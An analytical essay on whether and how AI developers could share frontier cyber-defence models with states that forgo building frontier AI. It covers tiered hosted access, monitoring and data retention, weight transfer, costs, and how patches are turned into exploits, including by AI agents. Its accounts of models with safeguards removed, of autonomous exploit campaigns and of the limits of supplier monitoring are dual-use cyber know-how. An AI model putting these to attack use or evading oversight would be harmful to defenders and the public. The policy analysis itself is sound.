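The gap between the tiers is wide. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests for advanced attack techniques with public access and 2.0% with Blue access, because the model's training still led it to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. An agreement that promised "access" without naming a tier could therefore leave a restraining state unable to run the tests it had expected. Anthropic's public Fable 5.2 and restricted Mythos 5.2, by contrast, are the same underlying model with different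 safeguards.

As of December 2026, Daybreak Red customers can use GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals, and can also use GPT-6 Cyber if OpenAI separately approves them. Governments apply through their own form. Under OpenAI's terms, no contract or purchase guarantees access.

OpenAI also helps with repairs. OpenAI's *Daybreak* describes $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for recipients such as local governments, infrastructure operators and community banks. In a separate open-source effort with the security firm Trail of Bits and others, engineers check the models' findings and develop patches before the maintainers see the findings. The work has produced 661 patches, of which maintainers have accepted 458.

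### The argument for differential access

Both programmes apply what the think tank IAPS calls differential access. Its paper *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, by Covino and Ee, argues that attackers can adopt new AI tools sooner because they face fewer legal and operational constraints, while hospitals and utilities lack the money and expertise to keep up. If everyone gets a model at the same time, attackers may benefit first. Developers can offset this by giving defenders earlier or fuller access.

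How much developers should restrict a capability depends on its risk. IAPS proposes that they share low-risk tools as widely as possible, which it calls Promote Access. Under Manage Access, they would give medium-risk tools to a controlled group and actively encourage the most important defenders to use them. Under Deny by Default, they would withhold capabilities on a par with those of a nation-state's hackers from everyone except selected defenders.

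This is a persuasive argument against both open release and total secrecy, but it is less helpful to a poor state that forgoes frontier AI. IAPS proposes that developers rank defenders by how securely they can use the tools and how much society or the wider security field depends on them. Such a state may rank low on both. For US defenders that lag behind, IAPS recommends grants, training and security services that the government provides directly. A supplier could offer the same to states that forgo frontier AI, but it would first have to treat that choice as a reason in itself to admit them.

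### Which governments got in, and who decided

No such reason played a part in 2026. Governments got access through alliances, economic importance and persistent lobbying.

OpenAI first approached America's closest intelligence partners. In April it began briefing members of the Five Eyes alliance to get them vetted for GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*. In its plan, OpenAI promised to work with "trusted democratic allies and partners" but, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*, did not specify which governments.

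Anthropic's early partners were mostly American. European allies pressed for access to Mythos, but at first only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate it, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*. In April, Anthropic proposed adding about 70 companies, but the White House objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing new participants with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The June expansion followed several weeks of consultation with American officials. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were among those that gained access, according to a Financial Times report cited in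 SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

Japan sought access to Mythos through the US Treasury. Officials from its three largest banks met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in May, and the American side signalled that it would look favourably on their request, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* reports that three weeks later Japan's finance minister announced that the government and several financial institutions had access.

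India, which was missing from the first list, had to push harder. Its finance minister confirmed in April that the government was raising the matter with Washington and Anthropic, according to Elets CIO's *India Engages US and Anthropic Over Mythos AI Access* (2026). A few Indian organisations got access in June, fewer than ten according to officials. The country's large IT services companies did not, as MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* reports, although they maintain software for clients around the world.

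India is the clearest example of a lower-income country that gained access, but few others have its market or diplomatic weight. Developments Today's *Defensive AI is advancing, but access is uneven* describes a widening gap between well-resourced organisations, which are becoming safer, and those without access, which are more exposed to attackers who also use AI. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to need the most advanced cyber tools, and says it intends to reach many more countries.

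Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) says that the companies choose who gets access. The dispute over the 70 companies suggests that the American government had at least as much influence over access to Mythos, and it now helps review every application for Anthropic's Specialized Access tier. The October programme replaces some of this bargaining with published requirements. A treaty could go further and entitle each restraining state to a named tier, a number of users, a deadline for decisions and written reasons for any refusal. Both the supplier and its government would have to accept these terms, since either could otherwise block an application.

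### The host sees the recipient's weaknesses

A state that is granted access still has to show the supplier its code, and after a year of use the supplier's records could reveal where the country's systems are weak. A foreign spy might steal those records, or the supplier's own government might demand them.

One answer is for the provider to keep less data. Anthropic's standard rule is to delete data automatically after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. But 30 days is long enough to copy a list of unpatched flaws, and those legal requirements are what a foreign government worries about.

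A better answer is to leave the records with the customer. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards store them in a cloud account that the customer controls, encrypted with the customer's own keys. Automated systems search the records for signs of misuse without Anthropic's staff having to read them. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, including large American banks, but was still preparing it for general use when it released Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's equivalent, Private Safety Processing, sends OpenAI a narrow warning signal without revealing the underlying requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Customers who want to use GPT-6 Cyber without OpenAI retaining their data must first set up Private Safety Processing.

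These systems protect stored records, but the model still has to process the code on computers that the supplier or its cloud partner runs. Anthropic's options also keep the records in accounts with Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which may not reassure a government worried mainly about American law.

Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears* reports that India has asked for Anthropic's models to run on computers inside the country. Local hosting would keep the code in India, but it would also put the model weights there, and the supplier would have to guard them against theft. If the supplier's staff still ran the machines, they might still be able to see the code.

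Confidential computing could help with both problems. It uses processors that keep data encrypted in memory to shield it from whoever operates the machine. The processor can give the user signed evidence of which program it is running. The recipient could check this evidence before sending code, and the supplier could use the same protection for weights hosted abroad. But researchers have broken several such designs, sometimes by tampering with the hardware, and whoever hosts the machine has the best opportunity to do that.

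A state can also decide what to submit. It might send its tax system's code to the host and keep its military networks out of the service. That reduces its exposure but leaves some of its most sensitive systems without the service's help.

### A government that both defends and attacks

When a bank asks for a less restricted model, the supplier can check that the bank exists, employs a security team and owns the systems it wants to test. The bank has no lawful reason to break into anyone else's systems. A government, by contrast, may have a cyber agency that protects hospitals and an intelligence service that breaks into foreign networks, both permitted by its own law and perhaps housed in the same building.

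The United States is an example, since the NSA both protects sensitive American networks and spies on foreign ones. According to a *Financial Times* report summarised by Small Wars Journal (2026), about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to help it use Mythos for intelligence purposes. Whether that included offensive operations was unconfirmed.

Existing checks are poorly suited to this problem. Axios reported that in April government applicants to OpenAI's programme went through the same vetting as commercial customers. Anthropic asks a government red team (staff who simulate attacks to test defences) for its name, leader and size, some evidence of skill, and confirmation that someone with authority over the systems has approved each test. A supplier can do little to verify that confirmation when it comes from a state. Monitoring may not help much either, because an agency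 scanning an operating system to protect its own ministries sends the same requests as one looking for a way into a neighbour's, and any flaw it finds is useful for both purposes.

The supplier can still limit the damage. It can admit a civilian response team and exclude the intelligence service, though information may pass between them. It can confine most users to products that return patches and do not write exploits. For commercial software, the agreement could require that every flaw be reported to the manufacturer within days, leaving a recipient little time to exploit it before a patch appeared. None of this would stop a determined government, but it would make the service a worse source of weapons than a model the government ran itself.

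Protecting the recipient's privacy makes misuse harder to police. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, warnings of suspected misuse go to the customer, whose own staff investigate them. That works for a bank with a rogue employee, but if the customer is a government and the misuse is its policy, the warning goes to the people responsible. OpenAI's arrangement fits states better in this respect, because the supplier gets a signal even though it cannot read the requests. A restraining state might accept that if the agreement specified what the signal could contain and gave the state a chance to respond before the supplier reduced its access.

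## The case for handing over models the recipient can run itself

Some governments would refuse a hosted service no matter how carefully an agreement limited the supplier's powers, because someone abroad could still end the service. Advocates of technological sovereignty, in Europe and among middle powers elsewhere, conclude that a state should hold the means of its own defence.

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) make this argument about frontier AI in general in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. They argue that armed forces and essential services should not rely on a system whose licence someone else can revoke. They propose that middle powers build frontier AI together, which a restraining state has promised not to do. In their view, adopting models that others have published reduces foreign dependence but does not end it. That may be the most independence available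 to a state that has given up building its own models.

Secrecy is a more practical reason. The water utility can upload its control program to a foreign service, but a military headquarters often cannot, because its rules forbid any connection between its secret networks and the internet, so the model has to run inside the building. This is possible with an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests such models for dangerous abilities, but its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also lists their benefits: users can host them privately, adapt them to a task, and keep a version that no provider can change or retire. Forkast (2026) warns that people could run Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, on networks cut off from the internet, where nobody can oversee its use, but a defence ministry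 might want the model for that reason.

Developers of open-weight models add that withholding achieves little, because attackers can already download capable ones. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that when the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, rather than a few closed providers controlling them. A month earlier Hugging Face, an American company that distributes open models, said it had used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against an OpenAI agent that broke into its systems. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 one day after the American government restricted access to two Anthropic models. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* links the growing appeal of open weights to such restrictions.

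### A lag of about half a year

The delay gained by withholding a model depends on how far the best open-weight models trail the closed ones. In July 2026 AISI put the gap in cyber ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out what a program does, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On simulated company networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, it matched a closed model released nearly seven months earlier.

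Stronger open models followed within weeks. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together that month. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic's study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, about five months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so.

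In the latest result, from December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that a model whose weights Moonshot AI published in November matches a closed model from June on three new simulated networks, though neither completed AISI's hardest one. Open models therefore lag closed ones by about half a year in late 2026. They are still far from reliable attackers. GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks in tests by the security firm Irregular, although this was the firm's best recorded result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

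The lag may matter less for defence than for attack, because a ministry that wants to repair its own software mostly needs to find the flaws. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in code and confirm that they are real. Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

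Nobody can be sure the lag will stay the same. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, find that the time open models take to catch up has halved with each new era of AI. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press developers not to publish models above some level of danger, which would widen the gap. The leading open-weight models in these tests all come from Chinese companies, so a change of policy in Beijing could also widen it quickly.

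If capable models circulate freely, that supports the case for transfer but also makes the offer less valuable. A state that forgoes frontier AI can download Kimi K3.1 Pro without promising anything. A supplier that wants a promise in return has to hand over something better, such as a newer model, one whose origin the recipient trusts more, or a tool that a small team can actually use.

### Five forms of transfer

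"Handing over a model" can mean several things, and they leave the recipient with very different powers.

| Form | Who can inspect it | Who can alter it | Who can copy it | Who updates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone | The developer publishes new versions; users can retrain their own copies |
| Licensed weights | The recipient | The recipient, within the licence | The recipient, though the licence may forbid passing copies on | The supplier sends new versions; the recipient can retrain if the licence allows |
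| Narrow model for one task | Whoever holds the weights | Whoever holds the weights | Whoever holds the weights | The supplier, or the recipient with fewer chips than a general model needs |
| Complete tool built around a model | The recipient, except for any part that stays hosted abroad | The recipient, with the same exception | The recipient, with the same exception | The recipient can replace parts, including the model |
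| Sealed weights on local hardware | The supplier; the recipient sees only answers | The supplier | The supplier, unless someone breaks the seal | The supplier, though the recipient may be able to refuse |

A recipient that runs the model itself can test it in private, as often as it likes, and know that the version it tested is the version it runs. Inspecting the weights is less useful than it sounds, because they are billions or trillions of numbers, and an engineer cannot read them to learn whether the developer trained in a hidden weakness.

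A licence can legally rule out uses that the weights technically allow. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibits most military uses, as Abecassis and colleagues point out, so a ministry could have the files but no right to use them for defence. An agreement between states would need its own licence that permits military defence and that the supplier cannot revoke at will.

Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, has released security-specific models called Antares, which are an example of a narrow transfer. They search code for vulnerabilities, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Cisco published the weights, but it could have licensed them to a few governments instead, because a developer can decide how narrow a model is separately from who may hold it.

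With sealed weights, the supplier uses confidential computing on a locked machine in the recipient's country, so local staff can send requests but cannot read or copy the model. The recipient's code stays in the building, and the machine can work without an internet connection. The recipient's independence depends on whether the machine needs fresh keys from the supplier. If it needs one every month, the supplier can still end the service by withholding it. If it needs none, the supplier cannot take the model back, and the recipient's government has years in which to try to open the machine. If the machine is offline, the supplier also receives no records from which to detect misuse.

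### The AI Cyber Challenge

The best evidence on a complete tool comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Teams built systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs and let the systems search 54 million lines of code.

Trail of Bits' *Buttercup* describes the system that came second. It combines static analysis, which examines code without running it, with fuzzing, which feeds a program many odd inputs to see which make it fail. An AI model guides the fuzzing, and the system also produces patches. At the water utility, a fuzzer might send the control program messages of different lengths until an overlong one crashed it.

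DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the results of the seven-team final. Together, the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, taking an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. In the semifinal a year earlier, the competing systems found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

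DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this is the cost of one successful submission, either a proof that a flaw exists or a patch for it. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that a team patched. The $8,300 figure overstates what one system would cost, because seven teams were searching the same code. Only $82,000 went on queries to AI models. Most of the rest paid for ordinary computing, so a state that adopted such a tool would need conventional servers as well as a model.

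DARPA has since confirmed that all seven systems are open source, so a state that forgoes frontier AI can take one now. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has formed a group to maintain the tools. One of them, FuzzingBrain, has found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, according to a summary of an OpenSSF post. Cybersecurity Dive describes the systems as much cheaper to run than Mythos.

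However, these systems rely partly on hosted models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every finalist $50,000 in credits to use them. A state that installed one of these systems on a secret network would have to replace the hosted models with open-weight ones, then test how many flaws the system still found.

### What it takes to run a model at home

Besides chips, electricity and engineers, a recipient needs current information. A model's training stops at some date, so a copy installed in January contains nothing about an attack first seen in March. Staff must supply it with bulletins about new flaws and attacks, and on a network cut off from the internet they must carry these in on checked disks. A state that runs its own model therefore still needs the alerts and indicators that output sharing provides.

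Retraining the model would take more work, because the agency would have to collect examples from its own networks, borrow or buy more chips, and check that the retrained model had not become worse at other tasks. Many agencies would find it easier to wait for the next published version.

Suppose an agency wants to run a model as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). The calculation below uses assumed prices.

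- **Memory:** At half a byte per parameter, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes. A server with eight chips of 288 gigabytes each holds 2.3 terabytes, which leaves room for the code under examination.
- **Machines:** Two such servers at $500,000 each, replaced after four years, cost $250,000 a year.
- **Electricity:** At 20 kilowatts per server including cooling, and 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the yearly bill is about $53,000.
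- **Staff:** Four specialists at $80,000 each cost $320,000. The analysts who check the findings are left out, since a hosted service needs them too.
- **Everything else:** Repairs, a guarded room and threat data come to $150,000.

Running its own two servers, including salaries, would cost the agency about $773,000 a year. AISI paid roughly $85 for a test run of 100 million tokens on a hosted closed model. At that price, the agency's own machines would become cheaper only above about 9,100 such runs a year, or 25 a day, and two servers might not be able to handle that many. If salaries were twice as high, the break-even point would rise to 35 runs a day. It would fall if a newer closed model cost more per run, as it might.

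A team of six could not read the results of 25 long runs a day, so saving money is a poor reason for a small state to host a model. The case for hosting rests instead on secrecy and independence. A large agency, or several small states sharing a data centre, might also save money.

### A transfer cannot be undone

The main objection is that the supplier cannot reverse the handover. It can close a hosted account at any time, but AISI notes that once a developer has published weights, people can remove the safeguards, pass copies on and run them where nobody can monitor their use. Licensed weights start with fewer holders but are just as easy to copy. The 1.4 terabytes in the example fit on one portable disk, so one dishonest employee could carry the model out of the building. With thirty recipients, a thief could choose the least secure of thirty data centres.

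A recipient might also pass the model to an ally, or a new government might disown the agreement. The supplier could give each state a slightly different copy so that it could trace a leak. That might deter a government that wanted the next version, but the supplier still could not recover a leaked model.

Attackers may also use a leaked model faster than defenders do. The Next Web reports that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety non-profit, told journalists that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more, but Papadatos considers that overstated.

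Experience so far settles little, because a few weeks of evidence are not enough for confidence either way. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), written in the autumn, revisits Lambert's earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. Lambert, who supports open models, had based this partly on how little had visibly changed in the month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. "Black October" followed, a rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software. Lambert still largely defends the claim but admits to being nervous about it, and now expects a period of expensive disruption.

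### Older and narrower models

Supporters of transfer reply that the supplier need not hand over its best model. A leak is dangerous only to the extent that it adds to what attackers can do with the models they already have, and an older or narrower model may add very little.

A supplier can test this before it transfers anything. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes such a test from August 2025. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, the company trained a copy to be as capable as possible at biological threats and hacking, then compared it with other open and closed models. The copy did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. A supplier could do the same with a model meant for a restraining state and compare it with the strongest open-weight model available at the time. On AISI's three networks, a model at the level of Mythos 5 would have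 passed this test from November 2026.

But this rule limits what the recipient gains. A model that adds nothing to what attackers can already download adds little for the recipient, which can download the same models. The remaining advantages would be a trusted supplier, a licence that covers military use, and help with installation. These could still matter a good deal to a state that does not want Chinese weights on its defence networks.

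An older model may also protect old software quite well. The systems in DARPA's contest used models from 2025 and still found most of the planted flaws. A tax system that nobody has examined for fifteen years probably contains many such flaws, and removing them would leave an attacker fewer easy ways in. An attacker with a newer model could still find flaws the older one missed, so the state would need to repeat the search with each new version.

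Limiting a model to a narrow task helps most when the task is defensive. A model that recognises malicious files or unusual network traffic is of little use to intruders except for testing their attacks, whereas one that finds flaws, as Antares does, helps attackers as well as defenders. In biology, developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, though that raises other difficulties.

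### A starting point for forbidden development

A transferred model could also help the recipient break its promise. Developers usually train a base model on an enormous amount of text, then improve it through post-training, which includes practice on graded tasks. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's description of its model, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training on the same base model. The newer model more than doubled GLM-5.2's performance on exploitation tests, and its cyber ability grew faster than Z.ai had expected.

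A restraining state with a general model's weights could try the same thing. It would have skipped the training run, which is the stage it could least afford. Abecassis and colleagues cite a projected cost of $1.1 billion for the leading training run of 2026. The state could also use the model to write research code or generate training data for a successor.

Hosted access carries some of this risk as well. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the American government, has accused Moonshot AI of "distilling" an Anthropic model, or training its own model on the other's answers. A host can at least notice an account that sends millions of suspicious questions, while a supplier that has handed over the weights cannot see what the model is asked.

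Limiting the number of chips is a better safeguard. Two servers are enough to run a large model and perhaps to retrain it lightly, but a serious attempt to push it beyond the frontier would take far more. An agreement could therefore cap the recipient's AI chips, allow inspectors to count them, and specify how much post-training the recipient may do. Without the limit on post-training, a state could improve a transferred model for years and still claim it had never developed one.

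The supplier could also choose a form that is hard to build on. A small model that only classifies network traffic is a poor base for a general one. Sealed weights would prevent retraining as long as the seal held, but they would also prevent the agency from adapting the model to the contractor's old program or to its own networks, which was one of its reasons for wanting the weights.

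## Whether attackers can turn shared fixes into exploits

A supplier that fears its model weights will leak can share only outputs, such as finished patches. Patches also leak information, because each one shows where a flaw was, but they leak less than weights would.

Suppose the manufacturer of the water utility's control program releases a version that rejects overlong messages. Anyone who has both the old and new versions can compare them. Almost all the code is the same, and the few new lines check message length. A careful reader will conclude that the old version lacked this check and that overlong messages caused a problem. Specialists call this comparison patch diffing. It is easier when the manufacturer publishes its source code (the text that programmers write), but it also works on the machine code that customers receive.

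Knowing where the flaw is helps an attacker only against utilities that have not installed the patch. Before the patch, an attacker would have had to search the whole program without knowing whether it contained a flaw. The 2017 attack that disrupted English hospitals came 59 days after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*). Those attackers did not need to study the patch, because an NSA exploit had leaked, according to Ezra and Zhang (2026) in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*. But the attack still harmed those who were late to install the patch, as attacks developed from patches do.

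### The 2008 experiment

Skilled people had compared patches by hand for years before *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) tested whether a computer could do the work. Given an old program P, its patched version P′, and a test φ that labels a program's behaviour safe or unsafe, the task is to find an input x for which φ(P(x)) is unsafe and φ(P′(x)) is safe.

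Their method worked because programmers often repair a flaw by adding a missing check. An input that fails the new check will probably harm the old program, which lets it through. An existing tool compared the old and fixed versions and listed the new checks. The researchers' own software then worked out an input that would fail one of them, and they ran the old program on that input to see whether it misbehaved.

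The researchers tried this on five Microsoft programs and produced an exploit for every one. Each took between 28 seconds and just over six minutes, and nearly all of the longest run was spent comparing the patched and unpatched versions. For three of the five flaws, the researchers knew of no public exploit. They concluded that anyone who has received a patch "should be considered armed with an exploit". At the time, it took about a day for 80% of computers using Windows Update to check for a new patch, so the first to receive one could have attacked most of the rest.

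The method handled only flaws that programmers had fixed by adding a check on input, and it could fail when an attack had to get past several new checks together. Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) objected that the experiment did not produce working exploits and had automated only one of many steps. The objection is partly fair, because the researchers used the word "exploit" broadly. One of their five exploits was a real attack that read private files, but another only froze the computer. The other three began as crashes, and the researchers had to launch them repeatedly before gaining control of the program.

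### What AI has added

Language models can attempt the steps that the 2008 software left to people. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an early experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of publicly known flaws, while its predecessor, open models and commercial scanners exploited none. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) describes a system of several AI agents that reproduces flaws from their entries in the public vulnerability catalogue.

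Two studies from 2026 tested whether AI could use patches to attack unpatched software. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave an AI agent only the patches for 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on devices from cloud servers to phones. The agent had no internet access and had to make the unpatched kernel crash at the flaw. Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, went further and asked models for working exploits, with the models' safeguards turned off. The table gives the results for the best model in each test.

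| Test | Patches | Flaws reproduced as a crash | Working exploits | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel (Pu and colleagues) | 100 | 56 | Not attempted | 19 minutes and $4 per patch on average |
| Firefox's JavaScript engine (Xiao and colleagues) | 18 | 14 | 8 | First exploit in under an hour, all eight in about 12 hours |
| Windows kernel (Xiao and colleagues) | 21 | 18 | 8 | About $2,000 per exploit |

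A crash proves that the attacker has found the flaw and can trigger it, but many crashes never lead to anything worse. When Pu and colleagues repeated the failed runs, the share of flaws reproduced rose to 64%.

The Anthropic tests show how recently the harder step became feasible. Mythos Preview produced the eight Firefox exploits, while Opus 4.8, a public model, produced two and weaker models one or none. On Windows, where the models had no source code, only Mythos Preview produced any. The tests were easier than a real attack in some ways. The Firefox trials used the JavaScript engine alone, not the whole browser, and the Windows flaws help only an attacker who can already run programs on the machine. The ability has spread since June, and by August GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download, could build complete exploits.

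Attackers now turn fixes into exploits outside the laboratory. GreyNoise, a company that runs decoy systems to observe attacks, followed one campaign against PaperCut, which schools and offices use to manage printing. PaperCut's maker published a security advisory on 27 August 2026. Four days later an attacker, probably Russian-speaking, downloaded the versions from before and after the patch and had AI agents compare them. Just under four hours after starting, the attacker broke into a real system in Australia. The next morning the agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, and they eventually reached 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. The agents used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, so American companies' safeguards on their own models would not have prevented the attack.

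The attacker had listed 28 countries to avoid, but the agents broke into systems in several of them, including Nigeria, Pakistan and South Africa. A small state therefore cannot assume that attackers will have no interest in it.

In November Google described exploit_agent, a system that needed even less supervision. Whenever the makers of a widely used web application released a security fix, the system worked out what had changed, built an exploit from the difference and launched it, according to *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026). *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) reports that attackers are moving from simple prompts to autonomous groups of agents like this one. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) adds that such tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave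 conspicuous traces, which gives defenders some chance of catching them.

### How soon attacks follow publication

Figures on the usual delay between a patch's release and its exploitation differ so much that they can seem contradictory. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026*, based on the work of Google's incident-response unit Mandiant, puts the average at an estimated minus seven days, meaning that attackers typically strike a week before a patch exists. Ezra and Zhang trace Mandiant's average from 63 days in 2018–19 to five in 2023 and minus one in 2024. They work for an investment firm, but they acknowledge that the average fell below zero before attackers had AI agents, which weakens any claim that AI caused the decline.

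*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) finds a much longer delay in data from the security company VulnCheck. Among 495 flaws that attackers were first known to exploit in the first half of 2026, the median gap between publication and exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Rapid7, another security company, found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing by CISA as exploited fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 in 2025.

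The average time from patch to attack can be negative if attackers exploit some flaws long before anyone patches them, even if they take months to exploit many others. The spread is therefore more informative than any single figure. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), attackers had exploited about 23% of the 495 flaws within a day of publication or earlier, and another 15% within a month. The remaining 61% took longer, including 11% that took more than four years. If the patches came out when the flaws became public, a state that installed every patch within a month would have fixed about three in five of these flaws before attackers exploited them.

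Garrity doubts that AI has changed much so far. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, roughly as many as in the same months of 2024 and 2025, although the number of published flaws had grown sharply. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI, attackers are known to have exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. This is good evidence against the claim that attackers now turn every patch into an exploit within hours. But the data end in June, before the PaperCut campaign and before anyone could download a model as strong as GLM-5.3. Evidence of exploitation also often emerges months late.

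### The exposure window

How badly a patch can hurt a late installer depends on two times, both counted from the moment an attacker can get the patch. The exploit time is how long the attacker needs to build a working exploit. The deployment time is how long it takes until the state has installed the patch. The difference is the exposure window:

exposure window = deployment time − exploit time, or zero if the result is negative

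If attackers needed 30 days to develop an exploit, a state that patches in three days and a state that patches in 30 would both avoid exposure. If attackers needed only one day, the first state would be exposed for two days and the second for 29. Thirty days used to be a realistic figure. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit. Further gains in speed would hardly matter, since cutting the time from a day to an hour would add only 23 hours to each state's exposure.

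The supplier can change these windows by changing who gets the patch and when. The next table keeps the exploit time at one day.

| Arrangement | Fast state (3 days to install) | Slow state (30 days to install) |
|---|---|---|
| Both states get the patch on the day of public release | 2 days exposed | 29 days exposed |
| The slow state gets it a week later | 2 | 36 |
| The slow state gets it two weeks early and it stays secret | 2 | 15 |
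| The slow state gets it two weeks early and it leaks at once | 16 | 29 |
| Automatic installation within a day in both states | 0 | 0 |

Simultaneous release saves the slow state only the extra week. The state still needs the 30 days to find the affected machines, test the patch and arrange a time to install it. Simultaneous release is also hard to achieve, because much of the delay builds up before any government is involved. The Firefox fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied were in Mozilla's public code for a median of 19 days before users received them. Pu and colleagues note that a fix to the main version of Linux often takes dozens of days to reach the versions people run, and sometimes more than half a year.

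Earlier delivery nearly halves the time the slow state is exposed, but only if nobody leaks the patch. If someone does, the slow state gains nothing, and the fast state is exposed for 16 days instead of two because it has to wait two weeks for a patch attackers already have. A supplier that offers early delivery to restraining states imposes that risk on all its other customers.

Automatic installation is the only arrangement in the table that shortens the 30 days. It works well for browsers and phones but suits the water utility less, because someone has to run the pumps by hand while a controller restarts, and a faulty patch would reach every pumping station on the same day.

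An attack can fail even if the target has not yet installed the fix. Security specialists interviewed in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) think that established controls can largely contain hacking by AI agents, and the PaperCut campaign partly supports this view. When GreyNoise last observed the campaign, the attacker had taken full control of the network at only 12 of the 395 organisations, although in many cases the attacker had not yet tried. Any organisation that had patched within four days would have been safe from this attacker.

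### Signatures and early warnings leak too

A signature can reveal as much as a patch, especially the longer-lasting kind, which describes the flaw itself. In *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures*, Brumley, Newsome and colleagues define a vulnerability signature as one that matches every exploit of a given flaw, so it in effect describes all the inputs that would work. If the water utility's firewall has a rule against messages above a certain length, anyone who can read the rule knows what to send to a utility that lacks it.

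An early warning about a flaw can leak before attackers have a patch to compare with the original software. Microsoft's Active Protections Program gives security companies advance details of flaws so they can prepare protections for their customers. *Microsoft reportedly cuts China's early access to bug disclosures, PoC exploit code* (2025) explains that members sign a non-disclosure agreement and typically receive the details two weeks before Microsoft's monthly patches.

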